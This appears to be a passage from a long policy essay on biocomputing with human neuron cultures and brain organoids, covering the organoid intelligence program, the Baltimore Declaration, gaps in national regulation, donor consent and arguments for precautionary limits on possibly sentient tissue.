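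The results so far favour Zador's view. Getting a culture to tell zero from one took the Dresden team dozens of sessions and careful selection of electrodes, and performance collapsed when the team added two more symbols. Guo answered a different objection, that organoids die, by calling such difficulties "typical engineering problems". That may be right about keeping cells alive, but it doesn't address Zador's point that healthy cells might still be the wrong material.

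Kagan's reply is more modest than his company's advertising. He told Spichak that biological networks cope better with noisy data and need much less data to learn. Chong likewise says that biological computing "supplements" AI where data is scarce, and suggests drug discovery, robotics and fraud detection as uses. Zador's argument is weaker against this narrower claim, because a material that is bad for general computing can still be good for particular tasks. But the evidence is thin, and some of the numbers need checking. Chong says cultures can need up to 5,000 times less data than standard programs, citing a comparison in which each played Pong for 20 minutes at 100 frames a second. He put that at roughly 1,200 frames, but 20 minutes at that rate is 120,000 frames.

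Jordan expects biocomputers to be "way more useful than quantum computers today" within ten years. Thomas Hartung doubts the cloud services are enough even for research, and thinks researchers still have to run systematic experiments in person.

If the sceptics are right, the market may stay small, which would limit the total amount of any harm. Their arguments don't make harm less likely in a given culture. Drug discovery, which Spichak reports is already under way on these platforms, could grow even if Zador is right, because it requires neurons that behave as they would in a brain, not neurons that outperform silicon. This also gives companies a reason to make the tissue more brain-like.

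## The organoid intelligence program and the Baltimore Declaration

Companies want more brain-like tissue, and so do researchers in a program led from Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore. The program's founders call it organoid intelligence, and they hope to get learning, memory and eventually useful computation from brain organoids rather than flat cultures. The program grew out of toxicology, and its best-known advocate, Thomas Hartung, directs the university's Center for Alternatives to Animal Testing.

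### From a workshop to a research field

The founders presented the program at an online workshop on 22–24 February 2022, where Hartung asked the participants, "Can we grow the next supercomputer in a lab?" His team had spent two years developing the idea along four tracks: ethics, organoids, electrical recording and data analysis, according to *First Organoid Intelligence (OI) workshop to form an OI community* (Morales Pantoja, Smirnova and colleagues, 2023).

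Frontiers, a scientific publisher, co-hosted and helped pay for the workshop. Its chief executive editor opened the meeting by explaining how a new flagship journal would promote the program's founding paper, with summaries for the public and a version for children. Participants had already received a draft. On 28 February 2023, Frontiers published the founding paper, the Baltimore Declaration and the workshop report together.

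The field's founding paper is *Organoid intelligence (OI)*, by Smirnova, Caffo and colleagues (2023). When they wrote it, they knew of no one who had used a brain organoid as a learning system. They base their case on the efficiency of the human brain. The Frontier supercomputer draws 21 megawatts, while the human brain, which they estimate to be about as fast, uses 10 to 20 watts, roughly a millionth as much. People also need only about ten examples to learn a simple "same" or "different" task, which machines in 2018 could not learn from ten million.

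These comparisons involve a whole adult brain, and a small piece of tissue may not be as efficient. Smirnova and colleagues call the comparisons illustrations and acknowledge that keeping cells alive also takes energy. National Geographic cites Johns Hopkins data suggesting that biocomputing could cut AI's energy use by a factor of between a million and ten billion, but in the founding paper the same two factors compare machines with people.

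### The plan in numbers

The organoids grown at Johns Hopkins are less than half a millimetre wide and contain fewer than 100,000 cells. The plan is to reach about 10 million. If the cells stay as densely packed, the diameter grows with the cube root of their number:

new diameter ≈ 0.5 mm × ∛(10,000,000 / 100,000) ≈ 2.3 mm

Nutrients soak only about 0.3 mm into the tissue, and cells deeper than that begin to starve. That is enough to reach the centre of a present-day organoid, but in one 2.3 mm wide, about 40 percent of the tissue would lie too deep. The plan therefore depends on tiny channels that act as blood vessels, carrying oxygen and nutrients in and waste out. The same channels could deliver neurotransmitters to chosen spots, so experimenters could also send input to the tissue chemically.

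Smirnova and colleagues also want better electrodes. They and others are developing soft shells that fold around an organoid, like a cap of EEG electrodes on a head. Another option is to insert a probe with four thin shanks. In an organoid 1 mm wide, about 500 of its electrodes would touch cells, and it could detect signals from roughly 14 percent of them.

The next step is to connect two brain organoids, one that receives complex input and one that controls an output device. Later versions would add a retinal organoid that responds to light, electronic sensors, and networks of many organoids. Software would train the tissue by feeding the results of its activity back to it.

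Smirnova and colleagues consider an organoid to have learned if it becomes more likely to produce, and to retain, a particular response to a particular pattern of stimulation. They also propose a molecular check using immediate early genes, which neurons rapidly switch on as they process information. Ideally, an input would switch on these genes in 10 to 30 percent of the neurons. A seizure might switch them on in far more, whereas a sparse response allows different inputs to activate different groups of cells. A group that stayed linked to its input could be a simple memory. The founders hope that such organoids will also help researchers study dementia and autism.

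### Building what sceptics say is missing

Much of this plan consists of adding features that organoids lack. Sceptics cite the lack of these features as a reason to think organoids aren't conscious. The table compares a typical list, from Nestor and Wilson's *Assessing the Utility of Organoid Intelligence* (2025), with the founding paper's proposals.

| Feature that sceptics find missing | What the founding paper proposes |
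|---|---|
| Size | About 10 million cells, up from under 100,000 |
| Blood supply | Channels carrying oxygen, nutrients and chemical signals |
| Senses | Retinal organoids and electronic sensors |
| A way to act | Control of machines, with feedback on the results |
| Long-range connections | More distinct regions and networks of organoids |
| A body to keep alive | No proposal |

An organoid with the first five features wouldn't necessarily be conscious, because sceptics usually treat them as necessary rather than sufficient. But nobody could still dismiss the possibility because organoids have no senses. Smirnova and colleagues accept that ethical concerns "will mount" as the work advances. They call this the Greely Dilemma, after the law professor Hank Greely: the better a model of the brain becomes, the more it raises the ethical problems that led researchers to use a model.

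They add that they don't aim to recreate human consciousness, only functions such as learning and cognition. This gives some reassurance about their motives but little about whether the tissue could become sentient, because nobody knows whether those functions can become sophisticated without any experience.

A separate paper comes close to providing an example for the table's last row. In *Neural Stimulation of Brain Organoids with Dynamic Patterns*, Pereira, Garcia and Muotri (2023) propose rewarding an organoid for more coherent firing with extra glucose, or with "transmitters that generate pleasurable sensations", such as dopamine. The proposal is for regenerative medicine and isn't part of the Johns Hopkins plan. Current organoids would probably feel no pleasure from the reward, and one that performed badly would only miss the extra reward. Still, the tissue's nourishment would depend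 partly on its performance, which is a step towards the riskiest design on theories that tie feeling to staying alive. Muotri also signed the Baltimore Declaration, whose signatories promise to guard against consciousness.

### What the Declaration commits its signatories to

*The Baltimore declaration toward the exploration of organoid intelligence*, by Hartung, Smirnova and colleagues (2023), has six paragraphs, one of which is about ethics. In that paragraph, the signatories say they must watch for any sign of consciousness in organoids, even partial consciousness, and take steps to prevent it. They also mention the rights of cell donors and call for continuing discussion with everyone affected, towards an accepted ethical framework. The other five paragraphs describe the field's benefits and technical challenges and invite other scientists to join.

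The promise to safeguard against consciousness is strong if read literally, but the text provides no way to enforce it. The text sets no threshold of size, activity or behaviour at which a laboratory must act, and it imposes no duty to stop, pause or even report. It also assigns nobody to check compliance and specifies no consequences for ignoring the promise, so a laboratory could carry out the entire technical plan and remain in good standing.

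According to Morales Pantoja and colleagues, the workshop's ethics group wanted "clear demarcations" between permitted research and research that nobody should pursue, and an ethicist in every grant or research team. The Declaration includes neither. Any numerical threshold chosen in 2022 would have been a guess, which is a fair reason to leave one out. Even without a threshold, the signatories could have promised to consult outsiders before giving an organoid a new sense.

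Forty-three people signed, more than half of them from Johns Hopkins. At least two, Lomax Boyd and Frederic Gilbert, work in bioethics or philosophy. Eight declared commercial ties:

- Hartung receives royalties from a patent on making brain organoids, licensed to the company AxoSim, and consults for it. Lena Smirnova is also a consultant, and two other signatories are employees.
- Brett Kagan works for Cortical Labs, owns shares in it and has patents related to the field.
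- Jens Schwamborn and Muotri co-founded companies that work with organoids.
- Monica Metea owns a consultancy in preclinical electrophysiology.

Two of the Declaration's three drafters had ties to an organoid company, and its terms impose no burden on any company. The signatories did disclose their interests, and people who know a technology well often have a stake in it. The Declaration also fits the current market poorly because it covers organoids, while Cortical Labs sells flat cultures. FinalSpark does rent out organoids, but nobody from FinalSpark signed.

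### Embedded ethics

The founders rely on what they call embedded ethics rather than fixed rules. Ethicists join the research team and raise questions as the work develops, instead of only reviewing a finished proposal from outside. Spichak reports that an ethicist attends all of Hartung's laboratory meetings so the group can discuss privacy or consciousness before a problem arises. Smirnova and colleagues admit that ethicists can't speak for the public, so they want an exchange in which researchers describe an application, ethicists analyse it, and members of the public with different moral views evaluate it.

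The main advantage of including ethicists in the project is that they hear about an experiment while it is still an idea and easy to change. But the founding paper gives them no power to veto or delay anything, so their influence depends on persuading the scientists. They may also come to share the project's ambitions. Boyd, for example, presented his ethics work at the workshop and then signed the Declaration. Someone outside the project should therefore review the work too, though Boyd's involvement doesn't make his judgement wrong.

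It's hard to say what embedded ethics has changed. *Brain organoids and organoid intelligence*, a 2024 review by Hartung and two colleagues, recommends the approach but gives no example of an experiment that ethicists altered, postponed or stopped. Spichak gives none either. The review describes a paper by Boyd and a co-author that bases moral status on four capacities, including agency and the ability to evaluate things. They argue that researchers would need behavioural studies, like those on animals, before attributing moral status to organoids. This is useful scholarship, but it isn't a decision made in a laboratory. Perhaps the ethicists changed some plans in conversation and nobody wrote it down. Publishing a short record of the concerns raised and the decisions taken would show what changed.

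Or perhaps there was little to change. Hartung told Spichak that the experiments are still very far from producing material relevant to ethicists. With regard to suffering, this is plausible for his own laboratory's organoids, which are tiny and immature. It's less convincing for the whole field, which now includes assembloids with several brain regions and organoids that have lived for years. Judging a threshold to be far away also requires some idea of where it is, and the founding paper acknowledges that scientists don't agree on criteria for consciousness. Donors' rights are already an ethical concern, whether or not the tissue can feel anything.

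### Results by 2026

The program's main experimental result came in 2025, when Alam El Din, Moenkemoeller and colleagues published *Human neural organoid microphysiological systems show the building blocks*. They measured how immediate early genes in organoids responded to chemicals, and studied input-specific short- and long-term changes in synapses. "Building blocks" is a fair description because learning needs synapses that change with use, but an organoid can have them without having learned to do anything.

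Groups outside Johns Hopkins produced the best-known demonstrations that neurons in a dish can adapt or compute. Mohapatra, Alam El Din and colleagues (2026) cite DishBrain, Brainoware and the cart-pole experiment as evidence of this in *Towards learning and memory risk assessment with human brain organoids*. They report that most organoids still resemble fetal or early postnatal tissue, that results vary between laboratories, and that organoids still need a better blood supply. Nobody has yet validated a functional measure for using organoids to assess risks to learning and memory.

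Participants at the 2022 workshop suggested recognizing handwritten digits as a test problem for organoids. The Dresden team has since tried a small version on a flat culture, with limited success. Work on joining organoids has progressed further. *Connecting Brain Organoids to Build Dynamic Neural Networks* describes linking two, three or four organoids with bundles of nerve fibres, sometimes in a loop, which changed their patterns of activity.

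The Johns Hopkins group has moved back towards toxicology. *Organoid intelligence for developmental neurotoxicity testing* set out the idea in 2024, and Mohapatra and colleagues develop it using heavy metals such as lead and methylmercury. They would expose organoids to a substance and measure whether it impairs their synapses' ability to change. The only accepted laboratory test of how chemicals affect the activity of developing neural networks uses rat neurons, so a human version could be valuable. It would need many small, nearly identical organoids rather than a few large ones, which reduces the pressure to scale up. Mohapatra and colleagues place ethics outside the scope of their review, which is reasonable for a short technical paper but odd for a group that says ethics should accompany every step.

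The program had quicker success with policymakers. According to Hartung's 2024 review, the US government added organoid intelligence to its biotechnology goals almost immediately, and the National Science Foundation planned a funding program called Engineering Organoid Intelligence.

### The argument over the name

Nestor and Wilson want scientists to drop the term "organoid intelligence". They argue that it encourages people to mistake ordinary electrical activity for a mind, and that new labels attract publicity and money before the evidence justifies them. They also fear that exaggerated claims will lead to unnecessary regulation. Michael Nestor is chief scientific officer of Autica Bio, a company that works with brain organoids, so he has a commercial interest too.

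Some of Nestor and Wilson's arguments are weak. They accuse the field of a "category mistake", an idea they take from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In Ryle's example, a visitor sees a university's colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is, as if it were another building. Ryle's point was that the mind isn't an extra thing behind what a person does. That gives no particular reason to deny intelligence to an organoid, and a follower of Ryle might ask what the organoid can do. They also compare the field to drug development, where the cost of each new medicine has doubled about every nine years. But they attribute part of that rise to stricter safety standards and competition from existing drugs, which have little to do with whether neurons can compute.

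Their complaint about the word is stronger. The Declaration's signatories chose "organoid intelligence" to match "artificial intelligence", and Stuff, a South African technology site, warned in 2025 that the name could suggest the two are comparable. Current AI systems can prove famous theorems, while trained organoids have balanced a simulated pole for several seconds. Still, a less impressive name would not change the plan to give organoids senses and a way to act, so the ethical question would remain.

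Smirnova and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They wrote in 2023 that words such as "cognition", "sentience" and "consciousness" can't be transferred directly from people to cell cultures. Their glossary defines sentience in organoids as "basic responsiveness to sensory input", the same weak sense that had caused the dispute over DishBrain.

Hartung's own review a year later says that DishBrain's neurons "can learn and exhibit sentience" without explaining the glossary's special meaning of the word. The glossary's entry for consciousness is also unclear. It describes a hypothetical organoid that is responsive to its environment and "aware of" it, with the second phrase in quotation marks and no explanation of what it adds. If it adds nothing, an organoid that reacts to light would already be conscious. If it means real experience, the glossary doesn't explain how to recognize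 it, and the signatories of the Declaration have promised to safeguard against something they haven't defined.

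## Which rules bind those who make, sell and use neuron cultures

Most rich countries have a body that checks the donation of the skin or blood sample from which neurons are made. Growing the neurons, renting them out and using them fall under ordinary rules on laboratory safety and consumer sales, which exist to protect people. Nothing in the law of Australia, Singapore, Switzerland, the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union appears to require anyone to approve what a customer with no university post or grant does to the cells. A programmer in Manchester could apparently rent a culture in Melbourne for a week, train it to predict share prices, and choose which pulses follow a wrong guess, all without needing approval under these laws.

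### How far the law follows the cells

British law gives the clearest example of where supervision stops. *Neural organoids* (2026), a report by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body, explains how the Human Tissue Act 2004 applies. Anyone who stores or uses a donor's cells for research needs the donor's consent, and the Human Tissue Authority licenses the premises. These rules apply to "relevant material", which section 53 defines as material that consists of or includes human cells, other than eggs and sperm. The Act excludes anything created outside the human body, even if it contains human cells. It therefore covers a skin sample but not the stem cells made from it, or the neuron cultures and other material grown from those stem cells.

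The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 similarly stops applying to embryonic stem cells once researchers have taken an embryo apart and made a stem cell line from it. A committee at the UK Stem Cell Bank then reviews projects that use such lines, but the bank is not a statutory regulator and compliance is voluntary. The committee has no role in projects that use reprogrammed skin or blood cells, the kind in a CL1.

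Parliament passed the 2004 Act after scandals over organs that hospitals had kept without consent. Researchers first made induced pluripotent stem cells two years later, so Parliament never decided that neuron cultures should go unsupervised.

Whether these laws apply also depends on the purpose of the work. The British consent rules cover research "in connection with disorders, or the functioning, of the human body", a description that fits predicting share prices poorly. The Human Research Act in Switzerland, where FinalSpark keeps its organoids, covers research on disease and on how the body is built and works, but excludes anonymised biological material. Singapore's Human Biomedical Research Act 2015 also defines the research it governs mainly by medical aims. A drug company that tests an epilepsy medicine on cultured neurons is therefore more likely to be covered than someone who trains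 the same neurons to trade shares, even if the cells undergo much the same treatment.

In Australia, where Cortical Labs is based, the National Statement on Ethical Conduct in Human Research calls for an ethics committee to review research on donated tissue. Following the Statement is mainly a condition of public funding, so a private company has more freedom than a university. State laws, such as Victoria's Human Tissue Act 1982, govern donation. These rules cover where tissue comes from and how people handle it, but they don't limit research based on what the tissue might feel.

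American federal rules depend largely on who funds the research. The Dickey–Wicker Amendment bars federal funding for research that creates or destroys embryos, and the National Institutes of Health funds embryonic stem cell research only on approved lines. Private funders can pay for work that the federal government will not support. The Nuffield Council describes organoids made from reprogrammed cells as largely unregulated at the federal level.

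The European Union leaves most regulation of neuron cultures to its member states. Its law on the safety of human cells covers cells meant for use in people. Germany is especially strict about embryonic stem cells. Scientists there may use only imported lines made before 1 May 2007, and a federal institute must approve each project. A German laboratory that starts from a skin sample avoids these restrictions, even if its culture behaves identically on a chip to one derived from an embryo.

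| Jurisdiction | Who or what checks the donation | Rules on growing the neurons | Rules on sale or rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Ethics committees; state tissue laws | General laboratory rules | State limits on trade in tissue |
| Singapore | Review boards under the 2015 Act | General laboratory rules | Ban on trade in human tissue; unclear for cultured neurons |
| Switzerland | Ethics committees under the Human Research Act | Human Research Act excludes anonymised material | Ban on paying for body parts for research |
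| United States | Review boards, mainly where donors are identifiable | Stem cell committees at some universities | No federal rule specific to cultures |
| United Kingdom | Human Tissue Authority; 2004 Act | None specific to reprogrammed cells | None specific to cultures |
| European Union | National law | National law, strict for embryonic lines in Germany | National law |

Many countries forbid trade in human tissue, but these bans may not cover neuron cultures. Lawmakers wrote them with organs and donations in mind, and the British ban covers only material for transplants. Laboratories have bought and sold human cell lines for decades. A company that rents out neurons can argue that it is selling its work on the cells rather than anyone's tissue. The question already matters in Singapore, where the partners behind the rack of CL1s announced the project before they had found suitable rules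 for it.

An EU directive that Britain also adopted bars patents on inventions whose commercial use would offend public policy or morality. European judges have used this rule to refuse patents on inventions that depend on destroying embryos. British guidance allows patents on inventions that use reprogrammed cells, provided they pass the usual tests. Refusing a patent wouldn't stop anyone from selling a neuron culture, because a patent only gives its owner the right to stop others from copying the invention.

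### Why research committees do not cover cultures

Universities have separate committees to review experiments on people and on animals. Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor, pointed out to The Scientist that a neural organoid is neither a person nor an animal.

Under US federal rules, a human subject is a living individual about whom a researcher obtains information or samples. This covers a person who donates blood, but not the neurons a laboratory later makes from it. If nobody can identify the donor from the cells, later work on them usually doesn't count as human-subjects research. Animal committees oversee research on live vertebrates. Britain's Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 protects living vertebrates other than humans, along with cephalopods such as octopuses.

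DishBrain's mouse neurons came from embryos, and an animal committee would normally review how researchers treat the mother. Once the neurons are on a chip, they are a cell culture, and the committee has no authority over them, just as it has none over cultured human neurons.

Simply extending an animal committee's powers to neuron cultures wouldn't help much. Such a committee weighs the pain and distress a procedure is likely to cause in a species whose capacities it knows. Participants at the 2025 Asilomar Conference doubted that this is enough even for animals with human grafts, since a graft might change those capacities. With a culture, the committee would have no known capacities to start from.

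Some American universities also have stem cell research oversight committees, which date from about twenty years ago and began with a narrow focus. Kate MacDuffie of the University of Washington says in The Transmitter's *What is the future of organoid and assembloid regulation?* that some of them now review all work on neural organoids and assembloids. She would rather strengthen these committees than create a new system. But not every institution that does stem cell research still has one, and many committees are short of resources. Each sets its own policies, and they have no consortium for comparing approaches. The committees belong to research institutions, so the programmer in Manchester has none to apply to.

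Committees like these review one proposal at a time. One working group at Asilomar noted that "we don't know how much neural organoid research is being done", and there is no central record of it. If twenty laboratories each added one brain region or one new sense, each committee could reasonably approve its own step without anyone considering the combined result.

National bodies sometimes review the whole field. In April 2021 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine released a report on organoids, cell transplants and chimeras (animals that carry human cells), which Heidt covered. The Academies thought it extremely unlikely that organoids would have anything recognizable as awareness, emotion or pain in the foreseeable future. The report came out a year before the DishBrain paper and four years before the CL1 went on sale. The Academies write such reports only when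 someone pays for them, and participants at Asilomar warned that there might never be another on organoids.

### The stem cell society's guidelines

The best-known rules for this research come from a professional body, the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR). Its guidelines require only a report to the institution for some experiments, require specialized review for others, and prohibit some entirely. According to the Asilomar conference's account, work on organoids in a dish needs no more than a report, however complex the organoid is.

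Pantula, Joshi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Transforming Brain Organoids Into Functional Platforms* that most guidelines treat organoids as ordinary laboratory models because nothing currently indicates that they are conscious or sentient. However, the ISSCR warns researchers to watch for new ethical problems as organoids mature or as laboratories join several together.

The lack of evidence of consciousness is a weaker reason for the exemption than it sounds, because nobody has a test that works on tissue in a dish. A better reason is that organoids lack most of the features that theories of consciousness require. But that reason weakens as laboratories add those features, and under the exemption no specialized committee has to check for them.

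The society has not revised this part of its guidelines since 2021. Its August 2025 update changed only the sections on embryo models, which are structures grown from stem cells to imitate an early embryo (ISSCR, 2025). The text on organoids therefore predates the DishBrain paper, the four-part pain-pathway assembloid and the cloud market in neuron cultures. Insoo Hyun, who now worries about large arrays of organoids built for computing, chaired the subcommittee on organoids and chimeras for the 2021 version. Some participants at Asilomar wondered whether a society of stem cell scientists has the expertise to judge sentience.

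No law requires anyone to follow the guidelines, but universities use them in local review, funders require or encourage compliance, and journals check for it in the papers they receive. A company that takes no grants and publishes nothing can ignore them. Cortical Labs publishes in scientific journals, and many of its customers work at universities, so the guidelines affect part of its business. They don't affect a private customer who wants a trading program and doesn't plan to write a paper.

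The passages about organoids also don't directly cover the flat cultures in a CL1. In *Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research*, Ishida, Kagan and colleagues (2026) argue that organoids and flat cultures differ only by degree. The paper reports the consensus of a working group that met in Singapore in 2024, and one of its six joint first authors is Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs, the company that sells the CL1. They make the point to discourage people from treating organoids as something wholly new, but if no sharp line separates the two kinds of culture, any future rule for organoids should cover flat cultures as well.

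### What donors agreed to

The donor may be the only outsider whose permission companies and laboratories need. Institutions differ in what they tell donors before they agree. Britain has no standard consent form for organoid research. The Nuffield Council heard that tissue banks tend to ask for generic consent, which covers a wide range of future research, and that their forms generally don't mention particular projects.

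Researchers have good reasons to ask donors for broad consent. A stem cell line can last indefinitely, and nobody can list every experiment that scientists will think of in the next thirty years, so Britain's Medical Research Council advises researchers to consider generic consent. Going back to donors would be expensive because laboratories don't routinely hold information about whose tissue a line came from. Some donors would also rather not be contacted again.

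Whether such consent covers a commercial computer depends first on what the form says. If it mentions commercial products, a company that rents out the neurons is probably within its terms. If it mentions only medical research, a customer who tests drugs on the neurons fits those terms better than one who uses them to trade shares. But in Britain the consent rules no longer apply to the cells by that stage, so using them in a way the form doesn't cover might have no legal consequence under the 2004 Act.

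The moral question is harder for the companies. In 2011 the Nuffield Council accepted generic consent on the condition that donors learn the range of possible uses and can set limits. People who gave skin cells fifteen years ago could not have been told that customers might one day rent the resulting neurons by the week. The Asilomar report lists reasons some of them might have refused: religious or moral objections to "human-machine hybrids", or a feeling that the use offends the dignity of human neural tissue. The Nuffield Council also gives sensitive or controversial research as a reason to seek specific consent, and a computer made of human neurons surely belongs in that category, whether or not it can feel.

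A donor who finds out and objects can in principle withdraw consent, but a laboratory that has already turned the tissue into a cell line and products may have no practical way to comply. Ishida and colleagues ask how far the right to withdraw should extend, and whether it should include organoids grown from a donor's cells.

Other kinds of consent include tiered consent, in which donors tick the uses they accept, and dynamic consent, in which they stay in contact and can update their choices. Donors could also agree to a system of oversight that will decide about later uses, instead of to the uses themselves. The evidence on what people prefer is mixed. In a 2017 public dialogue in Britain, some participants thought limits on generic consent could put them off taking part. In a later exercise across several European countries, most participants wanted some restrictions on broad consent,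 and they wanted to know who would own the tissue and who would share the profits.

The problem seems easy to fix for new donations. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommends that consent forms mention possible uses in neural organoids and similar models where these "can realistically be envisaged". Biocomputing has been on the market for several years, so anyone writing a form today can envisage it. Instead of tracing old donors, a company could recruit a few new ones who know exactly what it sells, and grow all its neurons from their cells.

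### Proposals since November 2025

In *The need for a global effort to attend to human neural organoid*, published in *Science* on 6 November 2025, Pașca, Testa, Greely and 14 others call for a permanent international process to watch and guide the field. The process would collect and share information about the research, promote discussion among scientists and the public, and offer guidance when needed. An existing or new organization could run it. The proposal covers research on organoids, assembloids and transplants. It isn't binding, and a company that rents out flat cultures could reasonably conclude that the proposal isn't meant for it.

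More than 70 people met at the Asilomar conference the following week to work out what the process should look like, with funding from the Dana Foundation and a Stanford neuroscience institute. The report, published in September 2026, recommends a first phase of two to three years in which a small team would draft guidelines, set up a way to monitor the field and design a permanent organization. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's executive summary (2026) calls for funding over five to ten years and clear direction on when research needs specialized review.

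The working groups mostly preferred guidance to binding rules, and wanted the guidance to be "light touch" and "not bureaucratic". *Building a framework for oversight of neural organoid and assembloid research* (Collins, 2026) reports a broad feeling at the meeting that fixed prohibitions could hold back treatments for brain disease. Participants suggested making voluntary guidance effective by having journals ask for proof of ethics review, funders attach conditions to grants, and professional societies expect their members to comply. These measures work well on academics, but they would not give Cortical Labs a reason to refuse a customer, or affect a customer who needs neither a grant nor a publication.

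Participants asked whether biocomputing needs its own form of consent, and what moral status a hybrid of organoid and machine might have. The report calls such questions "largely theoretical" because the work is so preliminary. That is fair for moral status, but not for consent or for the practice of growing and discarding human neurons to compute, since customers were already renting cultures by the time the report appeared. The report's list of subjects for the first guidelines includes donor consent for new applications, which would cover part of biocomputing. The report also calls for more involvement from industry, which would help.

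In April 2025, a national ethics committee in China issued guidelines that the Nuffield Council believes were the first anywhere to deal specifically with organoids. They call for specialized ethics committees, for donors to opt in again when research takes an unexpected turn, and for several methods of monitoring neural organoids for signs of consciousness. On paper, this goes further than any proposal from Asilomar. But the guidelines set no numerical thresholds, so a committee monitoring an organoid would still have to decide for itself which readings were too high.

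Stanford Law School's *Are Neural Organoids Part of “Neurotechnology”?* concludes that UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, formalized on 5 November 2025, probably doesn't cover neural organoids, though the wording leaves some room. The Recommendation isn't legally binding, but it has more standing than a conference report because UNESCO's member states voted for it. It defines neurotechnology to include devices, systems and procedures that directly measure, monitor or modulate the nervous system. The paper finds no mention of organoids in the text. It suggests that officials state explicitly, for now, that the rules don't cover them, because the drafters were thinking of medical and consumer devices.

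A CL1 fits the definition better than an organoid in an incubator does, because it is a device with hardware and software that both records from neurons and stimulates them. It may still fall outside the definition, because a layer of neurons on a chip is not a "nervous system" in ordinary usage, where the term refers to part of an animal or a person. Even if UNESCO read the phrase more broadly, the Recommendation would be a poor fit, since a culture has no privacy to protect and cannot consent to anything.

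Britain has the most concrete plans. The Nuffield Council's working group, chaired by the law professor Emily Jackson, decided not to ask for a new law now. It considers current organoids too simple to be sentient and thinks legislation would be premature and disproportionate. Instead, it asks the government to work out in advance how to regulate new biotechnologies, so that ministers can act quickly if the evidence changes. Jackson wrote for the Progress Educational Trust that she welcomes a planned Regulating for Growth Bill as a sign that ministers are rethinking their approach.

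In the meantime, the Council wants a framework to identify models that might be approaching sentience and send them for extra review. It lists as one possible reason for concern a computer connection that lets the tissue interact with its surroundings, which closed-loop cultures have. The Council also wants research institutions, including commercial ones, to log every project that uses neural organoids or similar models. It acknowledges that more of the research now happens in companies, which may have no ethics committee. It describes Cortical Labs and FinalSpark, and notes that FinalSpark's users don't have to disclose what they intend to do with the organoids. A log would be hard to keep if the company that keeps the tissue alive isn't told what its customers' projects are.

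The Council has no power to impose any of this. It concedes that no organisation is the obvious one to host a national register, and that nobody could compel laboratories to contribute without a new law.

In July 2026 the British Neuroscience Association (2026) reported that a meeting had agreed to form an alliance to write the guidance. The Nuffield Council formally announced the alliance on 29 October, in *New UK Stakeholder Alliance on neural organoid research formed* (2026). Its members include the Human Tissue Authority, the Health Research Authority and the unit that licenses animal experiments. The guidance is likely to cover consent, animal welfare and a shared understanding of what sentience means for this tissue. The alliance will also consider work that combines organoids with "computational technologies", which includes biocomputing. If the guidance follows the Council's recommendation,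 it will be written for companies as well as universities.

Even then it would be British advice, and the cultures that customers rent are in Melbourne, Singapore and Vevey. It could persuade the programmer in Manchester to behave differently, but it couldn't bind the programmer or the company. The alliance might have more influence over the supply of cells. The Nuffield Council recommends that British tissue banks refuse requests from abroad if the intended use would break British law or fall short of accepted British ethical standards. On that basis, a bank could turn down a foreign company that wanted cells for a computer. It would have trouble justifying the refusal now, because Britain has no accepted ethical standard for computing with neurons and the alliance has only just begun its work.

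## Whether to set limits before sentience can be tested

The new British alliance has to advise laboratories on tissue that might one day feel something, and it has no test that would tell them when. It can recommend limits now or wait until a test exists. The case for acting now is precautionary:

1. At some stage of development, cultured neural tissue has a realistic chance of being sentient.
2. No test will settle the matter before laboratories and companies reach that stage.
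3. If the tissue is sentient, the harm could be large, and repeated in every copy of the same system.
4. Modest limits would cost little.
5. So laboratories and companies should accept modest limits before anyone can test for sentience.

The case for setting limits before sentience can be tested does not depend on any existing culture feeling anything. It also does not determine what the limits should be, which is what much of the disagreement is about.

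### The premises

A sceptic could complain that the first premise is too easy to satisfy, since people can imagine almost anything becoming sentient at some stage. Kagan and colleagues raised a similar objection when the bioethicist Tsutomu Sawai and others urged precaution with organoids, partly on the basis of integrated information theory. According to *Playing Brains*, they said that nobody had found the evidence of consciousness that the theory would predict, and that banning such useful research might itself be unethical.

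Birch answers this kind of complaint by asking which theories have enough evidence behind them to guide policy. The most restrictive of these theories ties sentience to brain mechanisms that only primates have. The most generous ties it to the midbrain, or to anything that does the same job, such as the central complex in insect brains. Birch calls a system a "sentience candidate" if the evidence implies a chance of sentience that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough to identify risks to the system's welfare and design precautions.

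Severed spinal cords and single cells don't qualify. Birch also gives no practical weight to the full version of integrated information theory, the main theory on which today's flat cultures would be conscious. Under that version, even a kidney organoid would have some form of consciousness.

The first premise holds as long as the words "at some stage" are taken seriously. It supports limits that take effect when tissue reaches a certain stage, but gives no reason to restrict tissue that is nowhere near it. Wood and colleagues point out that biologists once doubted that the human brain's developmental processes could occur outside an embryo, until work with organoids proved them wrong. That failed prediction doesn't tell us which others will fail, but it is a reason not to base policy on the assumption that tissue will never reach the stage in question.

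If the second premise is right and no test is coming, nobody will ever be able to show that it is safe to lift the limits, so a temporary precaution could last forever. That would be a good argument against banning everything, but a rule can refer to something observable without claiming to detect sentience. Britain has done this with crabs, octopuses and their relatives. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics describes a review that judged these animals by eight criteria, some about nerves and some about behaviour. The review influenced Parliament's decision to protect them, though nobody had a test that proved they could feel.

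One can argue against the third premise that any feeling in a dish would be slight. Lavazza and Chinaia (2023), in *Human cerebral organoids*, interviewed scientists who work with organoids, and one or two of them thought that any consciousness would resemble that of flies or grasshoppers. They may be right, but lacking a body doesn't by itself protect tissue from suffering. Birch and Lomax Boyd both compare the risk to phantom limb pain. Birch adds that an organoid might also develop the brain's pathways for thirst or cold, which its surroundings might then trigger unpredictably.

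Suppose that each of the 1,000 CL1s that might one day run in Singapore had a one in a thousand chance of being sentient. The expected number of sentient cultures would be one, but because the cultures are nearly alike, it is more likely that none or almost all of them would be sentient than that exactly one would. Multiplying can also make a baseless worry look serious if the number of units is large enough. Birch's filter helps here too, because it requires evidence before anyone multiplies.

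Whether the fourth premise is true depends on which limits one has in mind.

### Four kinds of limit

In *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research*, Koplin and Savulescu sort organoids into three tiers. They say those that resemble a fetal brain before 20 weeks need only the ordinary rules for human tissue. They chose 20 weeks to be careful, because the estimates they cite put the start of consciousness at about 25 weeks and of pain at about 30.

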